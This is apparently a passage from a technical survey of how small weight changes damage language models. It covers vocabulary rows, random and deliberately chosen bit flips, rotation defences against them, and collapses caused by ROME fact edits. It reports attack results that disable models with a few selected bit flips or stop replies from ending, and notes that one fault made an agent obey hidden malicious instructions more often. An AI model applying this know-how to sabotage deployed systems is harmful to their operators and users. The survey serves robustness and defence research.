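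Changing an existing row follows the same logic. If a token has probability p and its logit changes by δ, the probability of every other token is divided by

1 − p + p e^δ.

If a token has a probability of one in a million, raising its logit by 20 increases its probability to 99.8% and divides every other token's probability by about 486. Lowering its logit by 20 raises the other probabilities by only about one part in a million. An output row can therefore harm other predictions far more when its score is too high than when it is too low.

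Lowering a token's score can still have a broad effect if every text needs that token. A chat model ends its reply by producing an end-of-sequence token. In *BitHydra*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) changed one to four bits in that token's output row in each of ten models with 1.5 to 16 billion parameters. Afterwards, 90 to 100% of each model's replies to 100 test prompts ran to the limit of 2,048 tokens. In Llama 3 8B, where one bit was enough, replies had previously averaged 260 tokens.

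The change leaves the probability ratios between all other tokens intact at any given position, so the model fails to stop but keeps its general language ability. It continues writing after its answer is complete, and Yan and colleagues found that some of the extra text revealed hidden instructions.

### Adding words to a finished model

Adding rows to the output layer can cause broad damage even when no existing weight changes. *Initializing New Word Embeddings for Pretrained Language Models* (Hewitt, 2021) adds the names "Aragorn", "Frodo" and "Lothlorien" as new tokens to GPT-2 small, a model with about 125 million parameters. By default, the software library at the time filled new rows with small random numbers. Three rows of 768 entries add 2,304 numbers, or about 0.002% of the model. Given the opening "Dogs are great because they are", the model then produced only the new names.

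Hewitt calculated the KL divergence that adding a zero row would cause on passages from Wikipedia. The divergence exceeded 60 at many positions in GPT-2 small, so Z, the sum of the exponentiated logits, was below e^−60 there. It was close to zero throughout for GPT-2 large, which did not show the failure. The damage therefore depends on the offset of the model's logits, which has no effect on its predictions before the row is added.

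By the same formula, setting an existing output row of GPT-2 small to zero should also be disastrous at those positions, even if the row's token never occurs in real text, because the token's logit would rise from strongly negative to 0. Hewitt only added rows, so this is a calculation and not an observed result.

Hewitt suggested that the negative offset arises by accident during training. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific cause, the common training algorithm Adam. The gradients of the output rows sum to zero, so plain gradient descent would leave the average row where it started. Adam divides each gradient by an estimate of its typical size, so the updates no longer sum to zero and the average row can drift. The drift is harmless in exact arithmetic, but in low-precision output layers, growing logits can precede a collapse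 of training.

Hewitt's remedy is to set each new row to the average of all n existing rows. The new logit is then the average of the old logits. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials:

e^z ≤ Z / n, and therefore KL ≤ log(1 + 1/n).

For GPT-2, which has 50,257 tokens, the divergence is at most 0.00002 at every position, whatever the hidden state. Adding 1,000 such rows raises the limit to only about 0.02. The guarantee holds only until a new token appears in the text, because the model then processes an input row it has not been trained on.

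Other methods give each new token a different starting row. *An Empirical Comparison of Vocabulary Expansion* (2024) describes several that combine existing rows with word vectors learned across languages. If the new row is a weighted average of existing rows, with positive weights that sum to one, its logit cannot exceed the highest old logit, so the new token can take at most half of the probability at any position. This limit is much weaker than the one for the plain average, but it rules out the kind of takeover that occurred in GPT-2 small.

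Hewitt also tested whether the starting values matter once training begins, by adding 100 common words to four models and training them for 500 steps. Perplexity fell faster with averaged rows in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and a 125-million-parameter model from EleutherAI. With small or zero rows, the first steps mostly removed probability from the new words. GPT-2 large, whose logits had no harmful offset, learned equally well with every method.

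Two techniques for stabilizing training also affect how safe a zero row is. Z-loss adds a penalty proportional to (log Z)², which is smallest when Z is 1. If Z were exactly 1, an added zero row would get half of the probability. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) proposes μ-centering, which subtracts the average output row from every row after each training step. The average row is then zero, so a zero row has the same guarantee as Hewitt's average. These consequences follow from the formulas, and neither technique was designed for adding words.

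### Directions that most hidden states share

Adding a vector Δ to a token's output row changes its logit by Δ · h, where h is the final hidden state. The token becomes more likely in contexts where this product is positive and less likely where it is negative. If most final hidden states have a component in a common direction, adding a vector along that direction raises the token's logit in almost every context, and subtracting it lowers the logit just as widely.

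Suppose that hidden states have 4,096 channels and a length of 64, and that their cosine with the common direction is 0.3. Adding a vector of length 1 in that direction to a token's output weights raises its logit by 64 × 0.3 = 19.2, which would increase its probability from one in a million to more than 99%. A vector of the same length in a random direction would typically change the logit by about 1, with a sign that varies between positions. Both edits can change the same number of weights, but only the first makes the token dominate the model's predictions.

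The hidden states of real models do share common directions. In models with up to 221 million parameters, Stollenwerk and colleagues found that the final hidden states align with the average output row. The strongly negative logits of undertrained tokens suggest the same for larger models, because one fixed row can suppress a token in every context only if the hidden states share a component. In the end-of-sequence experiment, the altered row was less aligned with the hidden state throughout the reply, which explains why such a small change kept the token from appearing. The last-layer outlier channels that push Llama 3 8B towards common words such as "the" also act in most contexts.

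### When both ends use the same matrix

Some models tie their embedding and unembedding matrices, meaning they use a single matrix for both. This saves a large share of the parameters in small models. In Pythia-70M, which does not tie them, the two matrices make up 73% of all parameters, compared with 9% in Pythia-2.8B. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish et al., 2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion parameters tie the matrices, while those with 8 billion or more do not. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 as tied and DeepSeek-V3 as untied.

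In a tied model, editing one row changes both a token's input embedding and the model's likelihood of producing that token. Suppose someone doubles a row to strengthen the token's input. A logit of 10 becomes 20, which multiplies the odds of producing the token by about 22,000, while a logit of −10 becomes −20, which makes the token even less likely. An edit meant for texts that contain the token can therefore change predictions in texts that don't.

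Training shapes the shared row mainly for its role in the output layer. Lopardo and colleagues compared a tied and an untied version of OLMo-1B, after finding the linear map that best aligned each pair of matrices. The tied matrix had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the untied output matrix but only 0.53 with the untied input matrix. The two versions had different training data, but in a comparison of GPT-Neo and Pythia, the tied matrix was again closer to the output matrix. Gradients from the output layer dominate early in training, and strengthening the input gradients reduced the bias toward the output. Editing a tied row to improve how a model represents an input token therefore overwrites numbers that training adjusted mostly for prediction.

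Few studies have measured the resulting damage. Tang and colleagues warn that GlitchEdit can affect the output layer of tied models, but it broke only 66 of about 440,000 normal tokens in the two Gemma 4 models they tested. The predecessors of these models are tied. If these models are too, the limit on weighted averages could explain why no edited token took over the predictions, since GlitchEdit mixes existing rows. The result is weak evidence about arbitrary edits, such as adding a large vector to a row.

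### Fine-tuning the vocabulary matrices

There is less direct evidence on fine-tuning that includes the embedding and output matrices than on adding or editing single rows. Hewitt measured perplexity only on text similar to the training data, so this test cannot detect damage to unrelated abilities.

Fine-tuning on a narrow collection of text can shift the output rows of tokens that never appear in it. If the input and output matrices are separate and there is no weight decay, the input rows of those tokens don't change. In the output matrix, however, every row receives a gradient at every position, and for an absent token that gradient is proportional to the token's predicted probability. Under plain gradient descent, the row of a token with a probability of one in a million barely moves, but Adam's rescaling can make the steps much larger. Whether this causes broad damage depends on whether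 the shifts raise or lower the absent tokens' scores relative to the others.

Extending a model's vocabulary and then continuing its pre-training can leave a few tokens undertrained without ruining the model. The developers of Rakuten 7B did this to add Japanese tokens to an existing model. Land and Bartolo confirmed 66 undertrained tokens in its vocabulary of 48,000. The added tokens among these 66 included a few fragments of longer words, such as most of the name of Waseda University. Such fragments rarely occur on their own, because the tokenizer normally merges them into the complete word.

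## Single-bit errors in stored weights

When a memory fault or a deliberate attack flips one bit of a stored weight, the damage ranges from nothing measurable to complete collapse. The damage depends on which bit flips and where the weight is in the network.

### How far one bit can move a weight

Many current language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. One bit holds the sign s, eight hold the exponent e (0 to 255), and seven hold the fraction m (0 to 127). Apart from special cases such as infinity, the value is

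w = (−1)^s · 2^(e − 127) · (1 + m/128).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, e = 126 and m = 0. Flipping one of its bits can have very different results:

| Flipped bit | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.504 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Each row of the table shows a change to a single weight. Flipping the second-highest exponent bit reduces this weight to almost zero. Flipping the highest exponent bit is far more dangerous. That bit is 0 in every weight with an absolute value below 1, so flipping it multiplies the weight by 2^128, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. When a later normalization squares the resulting activation, the square can exceed the largest number the format can hold, and infinite or undefined values can then spread through the rest of the computation.

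The INT8 format stores an integer q between −128 and 127, and the model computes the weight as q times a scale, usually shared by a whole row of weights. With a scale of 0.01, q = 50 represents 0.5. Flipping the lowest bit gives 51, or 0.51. The highest bit counts for −128, so flipping it gives −78, or −0.78. No flip can move a weight by more than 128 steps, which is about the size of the largest weight in the row. But the scale is a floating-point number, and an error in it changes every nonzero weight in the row.

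Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that models recovered from flipped bits best with integer formats, followed by FP16, FP32 and BF16. FP16 has only five exponent bits, so flipping the highest one multiplies a small weight by 65,536, compared with 2^128 in FP32 and BF16. FP32 has as many exponent bits as BF16, but they make up a quarter of its bits instead of half, so a random flip hits them less often. *From Bit-Position Sensitivity to Unequal Error Protection for DNN Inference Memory* (2026) reports a sudden boundary between harmless and harmful bit positions in transformers and image classifiers without attention. The boundary's position depended on the number format and varied somewhat between models.

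### Random errors

Radiation, ageing components and low voltage can flip bits at random. According to *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026), data-centre GPUs commonly use error-correcting codes that repair any single flipped bit in a 256-bit block and detect any two. The paper cites a 54-day training run of Llama 3 405B that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times. Older hardware often lacks such codes (Chen, Tan and colleagues, *Bit-Flip Error Resilience in LLMs*).

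Some studies flip two bits of one weight because common error-correcting codes cannot repair such an error. But if a code detects the error, the system would normally stop the program, so these experiments better describe memory with weaker protection.

Random errors do little harm on average. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) ran more than 13 million trials with faults in either weights or activations, mostly in models with up to eight billion parameters. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by at most 13.09% for any combination of model, task and fault type. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit in the FP16 weights of three models with roughly four to nine billion parameters. When the error was present from the start of the prompt, mean accuracy fell from 76.3% to 74.9% on ARC, a multiple-choice science test,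 and from 42.4% to 38.2% on HumanEval, a programming test.

Such averages can hide rare collapses. If a collapsed model scores 25% on ARC by guessing, collapse in fewer than 3% of trials could explain the whole drop.

Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) found this kind of uneven damage in newer models in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* In each run, they flipped two random bits of one weight while the model worked as an agent, using software tools. The accuracy of Qwen3.6-27B on HomeBench, a test of controlling household devices, fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and its average output became 51% longer. Most of the extra text came from a few runs in which the model repeated a single token until it reached the output limit.

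On AgentDojo, where each task can take several steps, this repetition occurred in 11.3% of the faulty runs with Qwen3.6-27B, 4.8% with Granite4.1-30B and 1.3% with Qwen3.8-27B. No agent recovered from it. Two random flips in a 16-bit weight have a one in eight chance of including the highest exponent bit. If the models used 16-bit weights, most flips of that bit in Granite4.1-30B and Qwen3.8-27B must have had no effect or caused something other than repetition.

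A random fault can also do narrow damage. Rubey and colleagues replayed one fault that had made Qwen3.6-27B obey malicious instructions hidden in its input. Across the whole benchmark, these instructions succeeded more often with the fault (43%, up from 31%), while the model's success rate on ordinary tasks went from 56% to 58%. They picked this fault because it had already caused a security failure, so it isn't typical.

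Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, tested a much higher error rate. They stored the main matrices of OPT-125M, a small model from Meta, in INT8 and flipped each bit with a probability of 0.0003, or about 200,000 flips per trial. In most of the 500 trials, perplexity stayed close to its normal value of about 25, but in 26 it exceeded 100, and in the worst it reached 6,442. The number of flips was nearly the same in every trial, so it can't explain this variation. When Liu and Chen replayed the faults from representative failures individually, they found single bits that caused collapse on their own, including one that raised perplexity from 25 to 2,480.

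The same error rate raised perplexity above 100 in 3.4% of 1,000 trials with Qwen2.5-7B, but in only 0.1% with Llama 2 7B, although both models had more than 15 million flipped bits per trial.

BF16 models tolerate far fewer random errors than INT8 models. When Ko and colleagues flipped bits in the weights and activations of Llama 3.1 8B at a rate of one in a billion, accuracy on ARC-Easy fell to chance in every trial. The error rate in the INT8 experiments was 300,000 times as high. The comparison is rough because Ko and colleagues' models have many more activations than weights, and errors in the activations contributed to the damage.

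Ko and colleagues also confined the errors to one bit position at a time in Llama 3.2 1B. Errors in the sign and fraction bits had little effect until they reached a rate of one in 100,000. An average of only 1.5 flips of the highest exponent bit per trial made the model collapse in 10 of 100 trials.

### Sign flips in the worst case

Worst-case tests measure how few deliberately chosen bit flips are enough to do harm, rather than how often a random error does. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) tested selected sign flips in three reasoning models on 50 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. A sign flip turns a weight w into −w, which changes it by twice as much as setting it to zero but keeps its magnitude.

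| Model | Original accuracy | After selected sign flips | After random sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 78% | 0% (2 flips) | 70% (27 flips) |
| Qwen3-4B | 86% | 4% (4 flips) | 80% (100 flips) |
| Nemotron Nano 8B | 94% | 0% (17 flips) | 92% (100 flips) |

The numbers of selected flips are upper limits, since a different choice of bits might do the same damage with fewer. Each problem is worth two percentage points, so the small losses after random flips are imprecise, but the collapses are clear. Qwen3-30B-A3B repeated a stock sentence instead of solving the problems.

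This model is a mixture of experts, and the two selected weights are in the down-projections of two different experts. Damaging these experts ruins the whole answer even though many tokens never use them. A test with an exponent flip suggests why. The damaged expert processed part of the prompt, and the reply was gibberish from its first tokens, although those tokens did not use that expert. Attention had probably carried the disturbance from the prompt to the reply. The two experts may be among the three that earlier studies found to be critical in this model, but Galil and colleagues do not make the comparison.

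Flipping the highest exponent bit of one selected weight reduced accuracy to 0% in all three models. Choosing the weight at random was almost as damaging in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where a single flip of the same bit lowered accuracy to 6%.

Image classifiers show the same contrast between selected and random sign flips. Two selected flips reduced ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%, but even 100,000 random flips did not consistently harm many of the 48 classifiers that Galil and colleagues tested.

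### Collapse within the normal range

An abnormally large weight is easy to detect, for example by comparing it with the other weights in its layer. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) tested whether changing one bit could still ruin a model if the new weight had to stay between the smallest and largest weights in its layer. The table gives accuracy on MMLU, where random guessing would score 25%. The INT8 columns cover changes to the 8-bit weights only.

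| Model | BF16 before | BF16 after one flip | INT8 before | INT8 after one flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 69% | 0% | 71% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70% | 0% | 67% | 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77% | 0% | 79% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 68% | 0% | 69% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72% | 0% | 64% | 4% (five flips) |

On SST-2, a test of judging film reviews, flipping one bit reduced the score of each of the seven BF16 models from between 83% and 96% to 0%. Scores could fall below chance because the evaluation required an exact answer.

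These results come from the most damaging of three runs, each with only 100 test questions, so they measure the worst case. The losses are still far too large to be sampling error. Flipping the bit selected on MMLU also lowered scores on other benchmarks. Qwen3-8B fell from 62% to 0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 83% to 41% on ARC-Easy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fell from 23% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 32% on ARC-Easy.

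In INT8, one bit was enough in 11 of the 14 combinations of model and test. The exceptions were Gemma 3 12B on both tests and Qwen3-4B on SST-2. The software leaves some parameters, including normalization gains and biases, in a 16-bit format. When Guo and colleagues also allowed changes to these, one bit was enough in all 14 combinations, so the decisive bit in the three exceptions must have been in a 16-bit parameter.

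A bit flip can change a weight greatly and still leave it within the normal range for its layer. In BF16, flipping one of the middle exponent bits turns 0.002 into about 0.5, which is 256 times as large but still normal in a layer with weights of up to 1. Setting a super weight to zero also leaves it within the normal range.

A small error in a weight can also cause severe damage if the weight multiplies a large input. An error of 0.1 changes the output by 0.01 if the input is 0.1, but by 14.1 if the input is 141. One changed bit raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.13 to 428,000, and Liu and Chen measured a peak of 141 in the input channel that the altered weight multiplied. In Llama 2 7B, one changed bit raised perplexity from 5.18 to 21,800. In these two cases and the OPT-125M case, the altered weight multiplied an input channel whose peak was among the top 0.3% in its layer. All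 three models used INT8, so none of the altered weights could take an extreme value.

A bit flip can make a network collapse while leaving the changed value within a plausible range, so defences that only check plausibility can miss it. Ko and colleagues' system sorts values into ranges, repairs errors that move a value into another range and treats the rest as harmless. In one version with four ranges, all positive values below 2 fall into the same range. Ko and colleagues report that the system preserves accuracy under frequent random errors, but it could miss a critical flip that keeps a value in the same range.

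### Spreading outliers by rotation

Liu and Chen's defence reduces the largest inputs instead of checking the weights. If X contains the inputs to a matrix W, the output is XW. For any rotation matrix Q, which satisfies QQᵀ = I,

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

One can therefore rotate the inputs and apply the opposite rotation to the stored weights without changing the result, apart from rounding.

Suppose two inputs are (10, 0) and their weights are (0.3, 0.1), so the output is 3. The rotation

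```
Q  =  1/√2 ·   1    1
               1   −1
```

turns the inputs into (7.07, 7.07) and the weights into (0.283, 0.141), and the output is still 3. Before the rotation, an error of 0.5 in the first weight would change the output by 5. Afterwards, the same error in either weight changes it by about 3.5.

A rotation that spreads one input evenly over n channels divides its size by √n. The peak of 141 in Qwen2.5-7B shrinks to about 3.1 when spread over 2,048 channels, although contributions from other channels can add to it. The rotation protects the network by removing such extreme inputs. It doesn't change the average squared effect of a fixed-size error in a random channel, because it preserves the length of the input vector.

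The method mixes channels with large peaks most thoroughly. In random-error tests with 1,000 trials per model, it prevented every collapse:

| Model | Trials above perplexity 100, unprotected | Worst perplexity, unprotected | Worst perplexity, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.2% | 226 | 15.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.1% | 153 | 12.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.1% | 934 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.4% | 32,500 | 8.4 |

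Having no failures in 1,000 trials is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%.

Rotation also helped against deliberately selected flips. Without protection, 2 to 18 flips raised perplexity above 100 in each of eight models. With rotation, OPT-125M needed 79 flips and Qwen2.5-0.5B needed 99, while the other six models remained below that perplexity after 100 flips. Reproducing the particular errors behind the three known one-bit collapses took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes in the rotated models, but different flips might do as much damage with fewer changes.

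Most of the benefit comes from rotation in general. An existing rotation method, designed to make models easier to compress, also prevented every collapse from random flips. The new method was clearly better only against selected flips in the three smallest models. But the rotation has to mix the right channels. When Liu and Chen assigned the same amount of mixing to random channels in Llama 2 7B, 100 selected flips raised perplexity to 181,000, compared with 5.31 when the mixing was assigned properly.

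The weights need rotating only once, but the model has to rotate its inputs every time it runs. Across four models, this made processing a prompt 5 to 14% slower and generating a token 0.5 to 10% slower. Storage grew by less than 0.6%.

The defence covers only the INT8 weights of the main matrices, leaving embeddings, scales and the stored description of the rotation unprotected. The normalization gains are also unprotected, because multiplying channels by different gains and then rotating them gives a different result from rotating first. The unprotected parameters include some of the 16-bit ones that made one-bit collapse possible in Gemma 3 12B. Liu and Chen did not test errors in BF16 weights, where rotation would probably help much less because dividing an error of 10³⁸ by 64 still leaves more than 10³⁶.

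## Single-fact edits that break the model

Model editing changes a fact stored in a language model by calculating new weights directly, without retraining. Common methods alter one or a few weight matrices and are designed to leave the model's other knowledge intact. In rare cases, a single edit has done as much damage as deleting a super weight.

### How ROME writes a fact

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced a widely used method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). It treats a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The paper's experiments suggested that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers supply such facts while the model processes the last token of the subject. ROME therefore edits the down-projection W of one of these blocks.

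The method needs two vectors. The key k is the intermediate vector that W multiplies at the subject's last token. It depends on the preceding text, so ROME averages it over about 20 short random prefixes. The value v is an output of W that makes the model predict the new object, for example "Paris". Gradient descent finds v without changing any weights. ROME then calculates the new matrix in one step:

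Ŵ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

C is the average of xxᵀ over the intermediate vectors x of 100,000 tokens from Wikipedia. Multiplying both sides by k confirms that the formula works. The factor (C⁻¹k)ᵀk then appears above and below the line and cancels, which leaves Ŵk = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. Any other input x also changes its output, by (v − Wk) times

(C⁻¹k)ᵀx / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk).

Of all the updates that map k to v, this one causes the smallest average squared change on the Wikipedia sample.

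In Llama 2 7B, a down-projection matrix has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45.1 million, 0.67% of the model's parameters. The update has rank one, so a column of 4,096 numbers and a row of 11,008 determine it, 15,104 numbers in total. The subject and C fix the row in advance, which leaves only the 4,096 numbers in v to optimize.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL with 7,500 false facts. After nearly every edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one, and it did so for 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. On prompts about related subjects, where the answers should not change, its success rate fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. But a failure that affects fewer than one edit in 250 can go unnoticed in such averages.

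### Collapse after one edit

In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures by using ROME to insert each of the 21,919 false facts in CounterFact, the dataset published with the method, starting from the original model each time. They counted a perplexity above 1,000 as a collapse. The table gives the perplexity and task scores for the worst edit in each model.

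| Model | Edits causing collapse | Perplexity | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77 (0.35%) | 68 → 179,838 | 70.8% → 52.7% | 40.0% → 25.7% | 44.6% → 0% |
| GPT-J | 85 (0.39%) | 50 → 184,391 | 75.4% → 51.9% | 49.5% → 26.2% | 61.4% → 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21 (0.10%) | 37 → 7,751 | 78.5% → 50.9% | 57.1% → 26.1% | 68.1% → 0.1% |

Guessing gives 50% on PIQA, 25% on HellaSwag and about 0% on LAMBADA, so the models had lost almost all their abilities. The original perplexities are higher than in other studies at least partly because the test text consists of isolated sentences.

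The usual check for side effects, which tests whether the edited model still gives the same answers to unrelated questions, can miss a collapse. One edit to GPT-2 XL changed the maker of a product named Motion from Apple to Microsoft. It passed this check perfectly but raised perplexity to 6,275. Another edit, which changed the location of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto, failed the check completely, yet perplexity stayed at 68.

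### A denominator near zero

ROME's published formula does not explain these collapses. Its denominator, (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, is a kind of squared length, so it is always positive and becomes small only if the key itself is small in this measure. The fault was in the software. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found that the code mixed two versions of the key. If k̄ is the key averaged over prefixes and k₀ is the key for the prompt without a prefix, the code added

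Δ = (v − Wk₀)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀk₀).

Multiplying Δ by k₀ gives v − Wk₀, so the edit still succeeds on the original prompt. But the denominator now combines two different vectors and can come close to zero.

The two keys are similar for most subjects, but they differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, as in "Minecraft, created by". Without a prefix, that token can attend only to itself, which gives it an unusual internal vector that it doesn't have when a prefix comes before it. Nearly all the collapses in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J involved subjects of this kind.

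Yang and colleagues compared the numerator and denominator of the update formula in edits that caused collapse and in ordinary edits. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 in the collapse cases and 9.60 in the ordinary ones. The averages were 0.04 and 12.78 in GPT-J, and 0.01 and 2.63 in Llama 2 7B. The numerators differed by less than a factor of four, and in Llama 2 7B the numerator was smaller in the collapse cases, so it was the tiny denominators that made the updates huge.

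A two-dimensional example shows how this happens. Suppose that C is the identity matrix, the averaged key is k̄ = (1, 0), and the output for the original prompt has to change by (2, −1). For an ordinary subject with k₀ = (0.9, 0.2), the denominator is 0.9. For a first-token subject with k₀ = (0.01, 1), it is 0.01. The code produces these updates:

```
ordinary subject:       2.2   0        first-token subject:     200   0
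                       −1.1   0                                −100   0
```

Both updates change the output for their own k₀ by (2, −1), as intended. But for an unrelated input (0.5, 0.5), the first changes the output by about (1.1, −0.6) and the second by (100, −50).

An update along k₀ would have needed entries no larger than 2 to produce the same change for the first-token subject. The code's update needed entries of up to 200 because the code used a direction that barely overlaps with k₀. Ordinary inputs share the direction the code used.

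*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces the effect with individual edits. Editing the model to place China in Antarctica, using the prompt "China is located on the continent of", raised perplexity 50-fold. The denominator and the size of the update were both about three orders of magnitude outside their normal ranges. A similar edit for Sri Lanka, whose name has more than one token, left perplexity nearly unchanged. Editing a one-token subject in the middle of a prompt also did not cause collapse.

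Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B normally avoid this failure because their input begins with a start-of-text token, so the subject never comes first. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, the same edits made all three models collapse.

In the 21 collapses in the unmodified Llama 2 7B, the subject instead ends in a full stop, as in "Call Cobbs, Jr." Yang and colleagues did not explain this pattern. Massive activations are a likely explanation, since Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in this model at the first full stop as well as at the first token. Without a prefix, the full stop in "Jr." is the first in the prompt. The example prefixes that Gupta and colleagues give contain a full stop, so the one in "Jr." comes second and would have an ordinary key. The keys with and without a prefix would again differ sharply, but no experiment has tested this.

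### How well the correction works

Yang and colleagues corrected the code by using the averaged key everywhere. After this fix, the highest perplexity among the edits that had caused collapse was 70.7 in GPT-2 XL (68.8 before editing), 51.8 in GPT-J (49.0 before) and 33.2 in Llama 2 7B (33.2 before).

The correction prevented the collapse, but most of these edits no longer changed the fact. They succeeded in 5% of cases in GPT-2 XL, 31% in GPT-J and 19% in Llama 2 7B. The corrected formula guarantees the new output for k̄, but a prompt that begins with the subject produces k₀ instead. Adding a random prefix to the test prompt raised success to between 91% and 100%, although the models applied the new fact to only 17 to 33% of paraphrases.

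Gupta and colleagues tested two consistent versions of the code on GPT-J, one using the averaged key throughout and the other using the unprefixed key throughout. After 5,000 sequential edits, the model assigned a higher probability to the new object than to the old one 97.9% of the time with the averaged key and 99.9% with the unprefixed key, compared with 62.4% with the original code. Neither version caused the sudden collapse, so the cause was the mixture of keys.

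### Gradual decline over many edits

Even with the corrected code, performance on other tasks declines as edits accumulate. *Rebuilding ROME* reports that the updates also grow, but smoothly instead of in one jump. This decline also occurs with sequences of edits to ordinary facts, whereas collapse from a single edit depends on the fact being edited.

The norm of the edited matrix, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, grows steadily during such sequences. *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* (2025) measured this norm under four editing methods in GPT-2 XL. It always increased, while the norms of the unedited layers stayed constant.

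In *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. They compared MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, with AlphaEdit, which restricts updates to directions that should not affect existing knowledge. Both methods changed five down-projection matrices, whose norms grew more than tenfold with MEMIT and doubled with AlphaEdit.

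The growth gives the edited blocks a larger share of the residual stream. After the MEMIT edits, these five feed-forward blocks accounted for 85% of the combined length of all the blocks' outputs. The share of one block rose from about 1% to almost 40%. The remaining blocks still computed their outputs, but those outputs had much less influence on the final prediction.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, explain why the growth accelerates. If C is the identity matrix, one edit changes the squared norm of W as follows:

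‖W_new‖² = ‖W_old‖² + (‖v_new‖² − ‖v_old‖²) / ‖k‖².

The matrix therefore grows whenever the new value vector is longer than the one it replaces. Liu and colleagues found that a larger matrix leads to longer new value vectors, which enlarge the matrix further. Its norm therefore grows roughly exponentially. If each edit added 0.1% to the squared norm, 5,000 edits would make the norm about 12 times as large.

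One remedy rescales each new value vector to a fixed length, measured on the unedited model. In Llama 3 8B, with one fact per edit, this postponed the collapse of editing performance from about 400 to 1,500 edits with MEMIT, and from about 4,000 edits to beyond the end of the 20,877-edit test with AlphaEdit. Most scores on general language tasks also remained stable, whereas with the older methods they fell to near zero within about 4,000 edits. Rescaling the value would not have prevented the single-edit failure, because there the numerator was close to normal and the denominator was wrong.

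Gupta and colleagues got a similar benefit with ENCORE, which penalizes changes to the matrix and stops optimizing v once the new object is the most probable answer. With ENCORE, Llama 3 8B kept its performance on six other tasks through 10,000 edits. Two different ways of limiting the growth preserved the models for longer, so the growth is probably a cause of the decline and not just a symptom.

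Growth in the norm of W is unlikely to be the only cause of the damage. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) avoids this growth by multiplying W by orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect W's outputs without changing its norm. *ManiEdit* (2026) tested a method with the same initials, MOSE, on edits that insert free text into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Scores on three language tasks fell substantially by 200 edits and were near zero by 500. If this is the same method and it preserved the norm as designed, changes in the direction of the outputs must have caused the damage.

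Some recent methods tolerate many more edits, but the results depend heavily on the test. *HiEdit* (2026) reports strong general performance after 20,000 edits, while the methods it was compared with declined sharply after 5,000. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) also tests up to 20,000 edits, using a method that protects the directions in which W stretches its inputs most. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026), however, reports that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit fail after only 2,000 edits.

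*EngramEdit* (2026) edits selected entries in a memory rather than a down-projection. The model reads this memory only when particular short sequences of tokens occur. After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. This fits the evidence on embedding rows, where edits to weights used for few texts also did little damage elsewhere.

### Equal numbers of edits, unequal damage

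The size and direction of an update predict the damage better than the number of facts or matrices edited. In their first study, Yang and colleagues compared the 107 facts that had caused single-edit collapse in at least one of their three models with 107 other facts chosen at random. They used the original ROME code to write each set into a fresh copy of Llama 2 7B, one fact after another.

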